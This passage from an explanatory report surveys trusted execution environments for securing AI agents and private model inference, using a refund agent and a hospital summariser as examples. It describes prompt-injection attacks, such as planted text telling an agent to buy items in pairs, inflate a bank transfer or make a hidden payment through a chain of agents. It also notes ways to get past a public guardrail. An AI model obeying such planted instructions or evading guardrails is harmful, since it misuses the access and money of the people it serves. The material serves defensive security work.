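|---|---|---|---|
| Key readable by the agent | The payment key | Anything the key permits | One TEE and a release policy |
| Key in an attested proxy | No payment key | Any request within the proxy's rules | A second TEE and rules for each operation |
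| Token for each task | A token for one task, valid for minutes | That task, whether or not it is justified | A provider that enforces narrow limits, and a protected issuer |

The proxy seems the best choice for most retailers because it works with the payment providers they already use. If a provider supports narrow tokens, the proxy can request them without sharing the broad key.

### Omega's privilege levels and policy checks

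Omega, the system by Bodea and colleagues that links CPU and GPU reports, enforces its rules inside the same confidential virtual machine as the agent. It uses a feature of SEV-SNP that divides one virtual machine into privilege levels, so that code at a less privileged level cannot read or change the memory of a more privileged one. The design has three levels:

- **Level 0** contains a small monitor that sets up the other levels and protects the measurements of the software loaded during boot.
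- **Level 1** contains the platform, which controls storage, the network and the GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts the agents and checks their actions.
- **Level 2** contains the agents and the model server. Each agent has its own memory and no direct access to the network or disk.

To use a tool, an agent must send a request to the orchestrator at level 1, which checks the request against a policy and either forwards it or returns an error. Even an attacker who controls the agent's code, not just its prompts, should not be able to turn off this check.

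A policy can name the permitted tools and agents, restrict the arguments of a call, limit the number of calls and require a person's approval. Written in Omega's policy language, a rule for the kettle might be:

```
allow :- functionIs("refund")
         ∧ eq(argVal("order"), 48213)
         ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 35)
         ∧ le(numCalls("refund"), 1)
```

Here "le" means "less than or equal to". Omega lets the agent's developer leave blanks in the rule for the user to fill in with each request. For refunds, the retailer's order system should fill in the blanks, because the published policy language has no command for looking up a price in a database.

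For each application, Omega also logs the agents' calls, the policy decisions and the results. It encrypts the entries so the host cannot read them, and adds a counter so the host cannot restore an old version of the log undetected. Users receive the relevant part of the log with each result and can check that it came from a genuine Omega system. After a disputed refund, the retailer could use the log to show which request the agent made and which rule allowed it, but not whether the customer's kettle was broken.

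Omega runs many agents in one virtual machine because separate ones are slow to start and use more resources. A confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's processors support only about 500 per server. Omega started an agent 181 times as fast and used about a tenth of the memory.

Agents running on Omega were tested on complete tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of real websites. Each turn, in which the model chooses an action and receives the result, took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. On average, it took 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers. Attestation took 25.5 seconds in total: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. The WebArena times exclude measuring these components. Omega can reuse most of these measurements, so a retailer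 would face this delay mainly at startup or after an update.

The prototype that Bodea and colleagues ran did not yet have the privilege-level isolation or the measured boot that the design calls for. They timed a switch between privilege levels at about 0.01 milliseconds, counted the switches WebArena would need, and estimated that switching would take at most 0.03% of the total time, so the speed figures would probably change little. The security claim is less certain, because no experiment tested whether a hijacked agent could reach the policy engine. The design also does not defend against physical attacks or side channels.

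### How far Omega's policies stop injection

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on five kinds of attack, adapted from a benchmark for agents that use tools. The attacks were attempts to steal data, repeat a purchase, open forbidden files, use privileged tools or change the amount of a bank transfer. Each used 20 user prompts and a planted instruction, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. Without a policy, 90% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, and with a policy none succeeded.

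The test shows that the engine reliably enforces a suitable policy, but not that developers will write one, because the researchers wrote their policies for attacks they already knew. In the repeated-purchase case, the planted text told the agent always to buy guitars in pairs, and the policy allowed only one purchase. A developer who had not thought of this attack might not have set a limit. The researchers also did not report giving an attacker the policy and asking for a way around it.

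A small error can also disable a rule without warning. The purchase policy printed in the paper permits the function "buy_item" but counts calls to "but_item". Since the agent never calls "but_item", the count would stay at zero and the agent could buy any number of guitars. This is probably a misprint, as the tested policy worked. But a retailer could make the same mistake in a live system and might not notice, because ordinary refunds would still go through. Retailers should therefore test their policies with requests that ought to fail.

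In the bank transfer case, the planted text told the agent to add 1,000 dollars to a 125-dollar payment, and Omega's policy was to ask the user to confirm the transfer. The Omega paper marks this result as dependent on that confirmation. A refund agent that works overnight has no employee to ask, and asking the customer doesn't help if the customer wrote the injection. An employee could review large refunds, but small ones need a limit taken from the order record.

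The policies did not stop the planted text from misleading the model. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks under normal conditions, 71.2% with the planted text, and 81% with both the planted text and the policy. The improvement came from error messages, which sometimes led the model to retry with the correct call. A much smaller DeepSeek model fell from 76% to 18.3% with the planted text, and adding the policy raised it only to 27.3%. An attacker who cannot steal money from the retailer may therefore still be able to stop its agent from paying legitimate refunds.

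### AgenTEE's separate virtual machines

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) separates the components more strictly than Omega does. It runs on a user's own device and uses Arm CCA to put the agent, the model and each outside application in different confidential virtual machines. Each owner attests its own virtual machine before sending it any secrets. The virtual machines then attest each other and exchange messages through shared memory that the host cannot read.

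In AgenTEE, a payment application keeps its own credentials, so a prompt-injected agent cannot copy them. The agent can still request a payment from the application, and AgenTEE has no policy engine like Omega's to check the request. The application would need its own refund rules, much as the proxy does.

AgenTEE took less than 5.15% longer than ordinary processes to answer a query. A chatbot with a small model took about 98 seconds to answer, compared with 93 seconds without the protection. Arm CCA hardware was not yet on sale, so the researchers used a prototype on a small development board. They measured the connection between the agent and the model but not a working payment application. They also excluded physical attacks, a significant gap for a device that an attacker could own or steal.

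### Proof that a guardrail ran

A user may also want evidence that an agent's developer has not skipped safety checks, even when the developer wants to keep the agent private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE to provide evidence that a particular public guardrail checked the agent's reply. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them.

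The developer puts the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program, which the TEE measures when it starts. The wrapper then loads the private agent and passes every message through the guardrail. For each reply, it requests a signed attestation that contains its measurement and the value

d = H(user's message || reply)

The user compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, then recomputes d. If both match and the signature is valid, this wrapper produced this reply to this message. The user learns nothing about the private agent's prompts or code.

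The researchers ran the system in an AWS Nitro Enclave with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. In simulated tampering, the user's check detected a modified guardrail in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the attestation in all 100, and a changed reply in all 100. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

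The guardrail itself was much less reliable than the proof. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. When it labelled a text unsafe, it was right 59% of the time, and it found only 54% of the unsafe texts. The F1 score combines these two figures, precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A perfect classifier would score 1. Here a user could receive an unsafe reply with a valid proof that the guardrail ran, because the guardrail missed the problem almost half the time.

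Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can try different wordings against a private copy until one gets through. The agent loads after the measurement, and if it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to get around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts, which cannot run code. Their tests used outside services for Llama Guard and for the agent's model. The attestation covers the wrapper that called those services but not the computers running them, so the user has to trust those computers separately. For these reasons, the researchers warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

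The method seems more useful with a simple rule than with a classifier such as a content filter. A polite request for an undeserved refund contains nothing that a content filter is designed to block. The retailer's bank would learn more from a proof that the wrapper compared every refund with the order record, because anyone can read that rule and see what it permits.

### AttestMCP and messages from tools

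Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Each tool runs behind an MCP server, and the responses from all servers usually go into the same model input. A compromised server that handles customer complaints could therefore return text that leads the agent to misuse a payment server.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes an extension called AttestMCP, in which a certificate authority signs a statement of what each server may do. The design involves no hardware report, although the name suggests one and Forough and colleagues list the system as backed by TEEs. A valid certificate therefore does not show which code the server is running. AttestMCP also authenticates each message, labels prompts that come from servers instead of the user, and asks the user before data moves from one server to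 another.

In 847 attack scenarios with five servers, AttestMCP reduced the share of successful attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 with cached certificates. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are well behind the models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

AttestMCP's reported security benefit may also come with a larger drop in completed tasks than the summary figures suggest. In the final test, attacks that crossed from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time without AttestMCP and 8.7% with it. In a separate comparison, blocking all data flow between servers also held attacks to 8.7%, but it cut the share of completed tasks from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user first, which is AttestMCP's default, left 31.7% of attacks successful and 87.4% of tasks completed. The paper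 does not explain why the default would match a complete block in the final test.

Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users read each permission request carefully, but they acknowledge that people may start clicking "Allow" out of habit. Most of the remaining successful attacks came from malicious text that a server was authorized to return. The refund agent faces this risk whenever it opens a complaint, because a properly certified server can pass along a customer's injected instructions unchanged.

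### Authority across a chain of agents

Checking authority becomes harder when agents pass tasks to one another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example that is close to the refund agent:

1. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One message contains a hidden instruction to make a payment.
3. The coordinator passes the instruction to a finance agent, but not the fact that the user had allowed it only to read.
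4. The finance agent sends the payment request with a valid credential.
5. The payment service recognises the finance agent and pays.

Attestation between the agents would not prevent this, because the finance agent's credential does not indicate to the payment service that the user asked only for a summary.

Forough and colleagues describe the general problem as combining attestations. Suppose the user has verified agent A, A has verified B, and B has verified C. Whether the user should trust C depends on what each check covered and on whether A and B had the right to vouch for others. Forough and colleagues found no complete method that combines the identity of the code with freshness, revocation and the limits of each delegation. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain, although OAuth handles a single step well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats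 and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests using TEEs to prove that a verified chain of people and agents approved an action, but describes adapting TEEs to language models as a significant engineering challenge.

Several proposals replace the finance agent's general credential with a signed grant that each agent can narrow but not widen:

permissions of the next agent ⊆ permissions of the previous agent

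In *DelegateGuard*, a trusted component turns the user's request into a first grant, which lists the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many times agents may pass the task on. The grant for summarising invoices would allow reading but not paying, so the coordinator would have no payment permission to pass on. This works only if the payment service checks the grant and the finance agent has no standing key of its own, because with such a key it could pay without showing a grant.

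The chain can also be trusted only if its first grant is genuine. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for carrying security information from one agent to the next, assigns each signing key to a single role, so someone who steals an intermediate agent's key can impersonate that agent but cannot create a new first grant. Stealing the key for first grants lets an attacker authorise anything, and the permission stays fraudulent even if every later step narrows it correctly. The service that signs first grants is therefore a better candidate for a TEE than most of the agents after it.

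A signature cannot establish what the user meant. An employee who tells an agent to "sort out this customer's complaint" hasn't said whether it may issue a refund, or for how much. A form with a field for the maximum amount gives an exact answer but makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use. A model could translate the request into a grant, but it might misread the employee, and if it has already read the complaint, any instructions the customer hid there could influence the grant.

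The retailer can avoid most of this problem by not giving any agent in the chain the authority to make payments. Any agent may propose a refund, and the proxy checks each proposal against the order record, however many agents handled it. This works because the order record is independent evidence of what the customer paid. There is no such record for prices that an agent negotiates with suppliers, so the agent's owner would have to set a spending limit in advance and have a person approve anything above it.

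## Keeping private data confidential during model inference

The hospital needs to know where each patient note exists as plaintext, who controls the machines that hold it, and how long it stays there. A proxy with refund rules would not help, because the hospital's summariser holds no payment key and cannot change records.

### The path of one patient note

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype whose prompts take much the same path as the hospital's notes would. It runs Meta's Llama-3 8B model in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. A gateway passes each request to a free machine but has no key to read it. A note would travel as follows:

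1. **Check.** The hospital's client asks the gateway for an attestation token that covers the processor and the GPU and commits to the machine's public key. The client verifies the token and sends nothing if a check fails.
2. **Encryption.** The client combines its own private key with the machine's public key to derive a shared secret, then encrypts the note with it. Only the routing information stays readable.
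3. **Routing.** The gateway forwards the ciphertext to the machine that the client checked.
4. **Processor.** Inside the confidential virtual machine, the server derives the same secret, decrypts the note and splits it into tokens.
5. **GPU.** The tokens cross to the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts them, runs the model and builds up the attention cache.
6. **Output.** The server encrypts the summary with the shared secret, so only the hospital's client can read it.
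7. **Deletion.** The server wipes the note, its part of the attention cache and any keys made for the request.

The attestation check at the start can fail to stop an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented this attack. These checks mainly verify which software is running, not which server the client has reached. A list of approved machines should make such a diversion harder.

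An OpenPcc machine keeps one key pair for as long as it runs, so anyone who extracted the private key could decrypt every note they had recorded since the machine started. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a prototype that creates new keys for each chat, so a stolen long-term key would not expose earlier conversations.

OpenPcc is less clear about deletion. Its design wipes the attention cache before the response leaves the machine, but its security analysis relies on the next request to overwrite GPU memory. If only the next request clears the memory, the last note of the evening could stay on the GPU until morning. A server that sends the summary word by word also cannot wipe the cache before it starts sending, because the model still needs the cache to generate the next word.

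Attestation cannot show that a particular note is gone, so someone has to read the server's program to confirm that it deletes notes.

### Data owner, model owner and service provider

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the data owner (here, the hospital), the model owner (the company that trained the summariser) and the service provider (the cloud company). The hospital doesn't want the other two to see its notes, and the model owner doesn't want the other two to copy its weights. The cloud company wants to assure both that it can't access the notes or the weights.

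Keeping data confidential and keeping weights confidential are independent goals. In one arrangement that the paper describes, the cloud company decrypts each request when it arrives and passes the plaintext to the TEE. The cloud company can then read the hospital's notes, even if the weights are protected from it. A supplier could truthfully call this "confidential inference", so the hospital should ask whether its notes stay encrypted until they are inside the TEE.

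The weights and the notes also reach the server differently. The server occasionally loads the weights, which are a large file, after a key service has checked the server's attestation. The notes arrive all day from many clients, and each client must check the attestation itself or rely on a key service to do so.

Model owners can also use TEEs to protect their weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's recommendations for models that would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state: a TEE with protection against physical attacks, an encryption key generated and kept inside the TEE, and audited code. The owner of such a model may even want to prevent its own staff from reading the weights.

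The two goals could conflict because the hospital wants to inspect the software that handles its notes, while the model owner wants to keep the model secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic resolve this by putting a generic loader in the TEE. The loader contains no secrets, so all three parties can read its source code. The model weights are encrypted and arrive separately. The same loader can run many models and rarely needs to change.

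The hospital still has to check that the running loader matches this source. If a reproducible build is not possible, the paper suggests comparing the compiled program with its source using binary analysis tools.

Encryption may also fail years later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may keep encrypted weights until a quantum computer or some other advance lets them decrypt them. Attackers could also record encrypted notes and decrypt them later, when a diagnosis may still be sensitive. OpenPcc's key exchange uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, so a hospital should prefer a service with a quantum-resistant exchange.

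### Two ways to bring in the GPU

A large model needs an accelerator, usually a GPU, and the protected boundary has to include it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches.

An accelerator with native support has its own TEE. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, turns off debugging features and produces its own attestation. In the simplest version, only the accelerator can decrypt the note and the processor forwards ciphertext, so the processor needs no TEE. In practice, the processor usually has to read the note to split it into tokens, so OpenPcc uses two TEEs, one on each chip, with an encrypted link between them.

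The other approach is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE. The hardware or the hypervisor allows only the TEE to use the accelerator, or the accelerator becomes part of a virtual machine that is itself the TEE. This works with chips that have no confidential mode, but the notes travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". A hospital that wants to keep the notes from the company housing the machine should therefore choose an accelerator with native support.

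Even with native support, the notes may be unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe plaintext in the accelerator's private memory, whereas OpenPcc and Biderman and colleagues describe the H100's memory as encrypted. The hospital should ask the supplier whether its hardware encrypts GPU memory, because isolation alone keeps out other software but may not stop someone with physical access to the memory.

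Models that need several GPUs raise a further problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their design, and OpenPcc's token covers one processor and one GPU. According to OpenPcc, NVIDIA has a method for attesting a group of its Hopper GPUs together with the switches that connect them, but nobody has settled how to attest GPUs from different makers as one system.

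### Where plaintext can leave the boundary

A load balancer is a server that spreads requests across many machines. In an ordinary web service, it often decrypts each request first, which would make the note readable outside the TEE. OpenPcc avoids this by leaving only the routing information unencrypted. Its gateway still sees the client's internet address, which would identify the hospital but not the patient. For a member of the public asking about a symptom, the address could be sensitive. Apple's service hides the address by sending requests through a relay that another company runs.

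**Prompt caches.** To save time, a service can keep the attention cache for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. If different customers share this cache, one may be able to guess another's prompt by sending likely beginnings and seeing which get faster responses. OpenPcc cites research on such leaks. The TEE cannot prevent them because they come from approved software working as designed. The service should give each hospital its own cache or turn prompt caching off.

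**Retrieval stores.** The summariser might search a patient's earlier records and add the relevant ones to the prompt. Forough and colleagues sketch a single-agent design in which the databases used for such searches are partly or wholly outside the protected boundary. The search terms can reveal as much as the records. The hospital could require the database to run in a separate attested TEE, but searching the records on its own systems and sending the results with the note would be simpler.

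Tool calls can also reveal private data. If the model looks up a rare drug on a public website, the website's operator can see that someone at the requesting address is asking about the drug. The operator may also receive part of the note if the model includes it in the query. A summariser doesn't need internet access, so the hospital should choose one whose measured software blocks internet access.

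**Logs and maintenance access.** Engineers normally diagnose a fault by logging in to the server and reading recent requests. OpenPcc's design removes remote login, the command shell and the package manager, leaving only a port for inference and attestation. This prevents engineers from reading the notes that way, but makes faults harder to fix. A provider can compensate by testing with invented notes and exporting only counts and error codes.

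**Abuse monitoring.** Many AI providers scan prompts for misuse and have staff review suspicious ones. Staff cannot review prompts that a TEE keeps confidential, but the provider can run an automatic filter inside the TEE that blocks a request without sending the text out. The filter's code must be open to inspection, because a filter that forwards suspicious prompts to staff would defeat the purpose of the TEE.

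Providers of public chatbots face a harder choice about monitoring. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the objections of Moxie Marlinspike, known for the encrypted messenger Signal. He now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. A provider that cannot read conversations may miss someone who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking ones. This risk matters less for the hospital, whose provider knows the customer and can restrict the service to summarising notes.

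### What outsiders can verify about deployed services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers to handle. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements. The servers must keep no user data after answering, technical means must enforce the guarantees, and staff must have no privileged access to running machines. An attacker must be unable to target a particular user, and outside researchers must be able to verify these protections.

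Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the software images in a public log. According to OpenPcc, some of the source code and the build system remain private, so researchers can inspect the program that runs but cannot rebuild it.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the security company's researchers received $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Such a flaw lets a crafted file path reach files outside the intended folder. The finding is evidence that outsiders can examine the system in detail, and that approved and attested software can have serious bugs. A 2026 audit report on Apple's provisioning system covers how Apple checks new servers before giving them certificates, but not the AI service itself.

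In June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs (Blackwell generation, according to NVIDIA) and Google's Titan security chip. Apple treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and holds it to the same transparency rules, rather than relying on the TEE alone to keep Google out. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from any input an attacker could send.

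Apple also keeps an append-only list of every Google Cloud machine in the service, which should help against an attacker who diverts users to a machine outside Google's data centres. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must lead to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who forged one vendor's reports would still fail the other check.

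Outsiders could not check all of this at launch. Apple promised to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live test machines, and said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. Google Cloud describes the host software as open source. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year and that Apple's own servers would keep running in parallel.

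Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, gives outsiders much less to inspect. OpenPcc reports that the service uses AMD SEV-SNP and Google's TPU chips with a proprietary form of attestation, and that Google publishes neither the source code nor the binaries. A user's device might be able to confirm that the servers are running the expected software, but researchers cannot find out what that software does with a prompt.

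Meta built Private Processing so WhatsApp users could have AI summarise their encrypted messages without Meta reading them. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta commits to making the AI features optional, telling users when they are in use, and letting users exclude their most sensitive chats. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Incognito Chat, a text-only chatbot built on the same system. Incognito Chat runs on AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so Meta doesn't make the chips that secure the service.

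Meta also commissioned an audit before launch and allowed its publication. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched. The auditors concluded that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". The diversion flaw that SC Media reported three months later also affected Private Processing. A published audit is therefore useful evidence about the version the auditors examined, but it does not guarantee that the system will remain secure.

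| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can examine | What users take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own servers | Apple chips | Published software images and part of the source | Apple's chips, certificates and private build system |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | Open-source host software; Apple has promised all binaries | Apple's approval of new software, and the completion of the promised protections |
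| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors, Google TPUs | Attestation in Google's own form | What the software does, and Google's chips |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors, NVIDIA GPUs | A public audit made before launch | That later versions are as sound as the audited one |

To process patient notes, a hospital would more likely rent confidential machines from a cloud company, or use a supplier that does, than send the notes to one of these consumer services. InfoQ reports that Google has a preview of confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, and that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation independent of Google. The hospital or its supplier can choose and measure the inference software on such machines, which gives it more control than a finished service would.

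The cloud company may still control part of the virtual machine. Biderman and colleagues designed their system to avoid trusting the cloud company, but they ran it on Azure machines with closed-source virtual machine code, so they had to trust Microsoft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS's Nitro system is designed to prevent any operator access. AWS includes this in its service terms, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the claim in 2023. The terms and the review are better evidence than an ordinary privacy policy, but the hospital cannot repeat the review itself.

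AI labs have published less that a customer can use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a design, and OpenPcc points out that it was published without code or binaries. A hospital that uses a lab's ordinary interface should assume the lab can read its notes unless the hospital's client can verify an attestation before sending them.

### OpenPcc's criticism of closed designs

OpenPcc's main criticism of Apple's design is that a company should not vouch for its own service. Apple designs the chips in its original servers, issues their certificates, writes the software and runs the machines. If an Apple insider compromised the root of trust, users would have no independent way to detect the compromise. In OpenPcc's design, the processor and GPU makers vouch for a machine that someone else runs.

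Apple's expansion to Google Cloud largely addresses this criticism for the new servers, because it requires roots of trust from independent vendors. The criticism still applies to Apple's own servers. It doesn't apply in the same way to Meta, which OpenPcc leaves out of its comparison.

OpenPcc also objects that no other provider can adopt these systems. A regional hosting company cannot buy Apple's servers or rebuild Google's software. This matters to a hospital that has to keep its notes in a particular country or wants to be able to change suppliers.

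The comparison in OpenPcc favours its own system. It scores OpenPcc and six existing designs on seven properties, and only OpenPcc gets full marks on all seven. But it credits OpenPcc with reproducible builds and user anonymity, which a later section acknowledges the prototype lacks. It also gives Google full marks for separating the operator from the root of trust, although the paper's text criticises Google for combining them.

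The prototype's checks are also too loose for patient data. Its client accepts a machine with outdated firmware, and the implementation section lists only one virtual machine measurement, that of the virtual firmware. If the client checks nothing else, the operator could replace the inference program with one that saves the notes. OpenPcc is more useful to a hospital as a list of requirements than as software to install.

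### The EFF's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, doubts that TEEs can make AI features compatible with encrypted messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write that end-to-end encryption provides a mathematical guarantee that the company running the messenger cannot read the messages. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's phone. The conflict arises when the phone sends messages to the company's servers for processing.

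*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post by dkg accompanying an article for the ACLU, similarly argues that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. Meta's servers never hold a key to messages under ordinary end-to-end encryption, but Private Processing decrypts them on a machine that Meta owns, in a building it controls, using software it wrote. The user's privacy then depends on whether the chip can prevent Meta from reading the messages. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* adds that people tend to treat an AI assistant as a personal tool, although it belongs to a company that controls access to the data.

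Group chats also raise a question of consent, because when one member asks for a summary, the server processes everyone's messages, including those of people who never agreed to it.

Defenders of TEEs compare them with servers whose operators can read everything, which are the alternative for someone who would otherwise use an ordinary chatbot. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* points out that people often want a cloud company to search or analyse their data, and that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it.

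Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, adds that privacy fears also do harm, because a person who does not feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed legal protection similar to professional secrecy for conversations with AI. Barczentewicz is sympathetic but argues that the strongest version of this idea needs technical protection, not just a provider's promise.

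The EFF seems right about private messages, because they already have end-to-end encryption and sending them to a company's TEE weakens that guarantee. But if the hospital already sends its notes to a server whose operator can read them, a TEE is an improvement, even if it falls short of end-to-end encryption.

### The effect on speed

Most of the delay in confidential mode comes from moving data. The GPU computes at normal speed, but the system has to encrypt everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU, including the commands that start each piece of work. A small model finishes each piece quickly, so these transfers take up a larger share of its time.

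In May 2025, Biderman and colleagues measured how much confidential mode slows inference on an H100 with an AMD SEV-SNP processor. Averaged over batch sizes (the number of requests handled together), the reduction in queries per second was 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.3% for one with 32 billion. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* presents TEEChat, which uses the same types of chip. A straightforward version, written with the standard PyTorch library, took 1.87 times as long with protection as without it. After the researchers optimised the data transfers, TEEChat added about 1% to the response time for models with more than 30 billion parameters.

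Other studies also report modest performance losses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found 4% to 8% lower throughput on H100 GPUs. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found almost no loss for Llama-3.1 70B on an H100, but a larger loss for the same model on the newer H200. *EnclaveX* (2026) used an H200 with Intel TDX and found that the loss for Llama-3.1 8B shrank as batches and inputs grew.

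| Study | Date | Hardware | Model | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | 2024 | H100 | Llama-3.1 70B | Close to zero |
| Biderman and colleagues | May 2025 | H100, SEV-SNP | 3 and 32 billion parameters | 22% and 0.3% fewer queries per second |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | September 2025 | H100 | Several sizes of batch and input | 4% to 8% lower throughput |
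| *OpenPcc* | June 2026 | H100, TDX | Llama-3 8B | Median 6.7% longer to the first token, 3.8% slower after that |

The studies disagree about how large batches affect the overhead. Biderman and colleagues found that it rose significantly with 32 or more requests at a time, whereas *Confidential LLM Inference* and *EnclaveX* found that it fell. Differences in the server software may explain the disagreement. A hospital that summarises thousands of notes overnight should therefore test its own workload with confidential mode on and off.

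Protecting data during inference slows short requests the most. In OpenPcc's tests, the delay before the first token rose by 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt, but barely rose for large batches of long prompts. Patient notes are usually much longer than 32 tokens, and a doctor would hardly notice a few extra milliseconds.

Attestation adds a delay that the client can spread over many requests. In OpenPcc, getting a token takes about 2,032 milliseconds and checking it takes 1.53. If the client sends N notes before it needs a new token, the average cost per note in milliseconds is

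2,032 / N + 1.53

The delay is about two seconds for one note, or about 22 milliseconds per note when spread over 100 notes. Tokens last five minutes, so a busy hospital would have very little delay per note, while a doctor who sends one note an hour would wait two seconds each time unless the client fetched the token in advance.

A hospital with a light workload could also do without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters entirely on Intel processors. Turning on TDX or SGX protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. The study found that protected CPUs can be cheaper or more secure than a confidential GPU.

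There is much less public evidence on models that run across several GPUs. OpenPcc, EnclaveX and Biderman and colleagues all tested models small enough for one GPU, and OpenPcc notes that frontier models do not fit on a single H100. Splitting a model across GPUs adds traffic between them, which the system must also protect. The low overheads above therefore may not apply to the largest models.

### Alternatives to a TEE

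Cryptographic methods remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are still too slow for the hospital. OpenPcc cites THOR, a system based on homomorphic encryption that generates about 0.2 tokens per second. A 200-token summary would take nearly 17 minutes, compared with just over two seconds at OpenPcc's 88 tokens per second. SPRINT uses secure multi-party computation, which requires several servers whose operators do not collude. The model also needs extra training first. Both systems hide the content of a prompt but not metadata such as who sent it.

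Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, expect a gradual transition. They recommend TEEs for large-scale use today, followed by designs that add cryptography to reduce reliance on the hardware, with fully homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal. This order seems sensible, because a hospital that waited for fully homomorphic encryption would be sending its notes unprotected in the meantime.

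Running the model locally gives the strongest protection from a cloud company, because the notes never reach the company. On a phone, this limits the size of the model. A hospital can buy its own GPU server, but it then has to maintain the server, and its own administrators become the infrastructure operators. The hospital also needs a model whose owner will give it a copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a model owner can use TEEs to install encrypted weights on a customer's machines without the customer being able to read them.

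Biderman and colleagues developed Minions, which sends less data to the cloud by having a small local model work with a large cloud model. This cut the cost of using the cloud model to between a fifth and a thirtieth of the original, with little or no loss of quality. Minions alone does not protect the data the local model sends, so the researchers then built their TEE prototype.

The easiest alternative is a zero-retention contract, in which the provider promises not to store prompts or responses. It works with any model at full speed. But the provider's servers still hold each note as plaintext while they process it, and the hospital usually cannot check whether a copy remains. A court may also require a provider to keep data it would otherwise delete. Barczentewicz mentions OpenAI's litigation with the New York Times when warning about the exposure of intimate fragments of people's conversations.

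If the hospital uses a cloud service, it should have both a contract and a TEE, because they protect against different failures. The contract can cover metadata, support staff and any text that leaves the TEE, while the TEE protects notes from an intruder whom a contract would not stop. If a model on the hospital's own server summarises notes well enough, though, the hospital can avoid most of these questions by keeping the notes in the building.

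## How trusted execution environments have been broken

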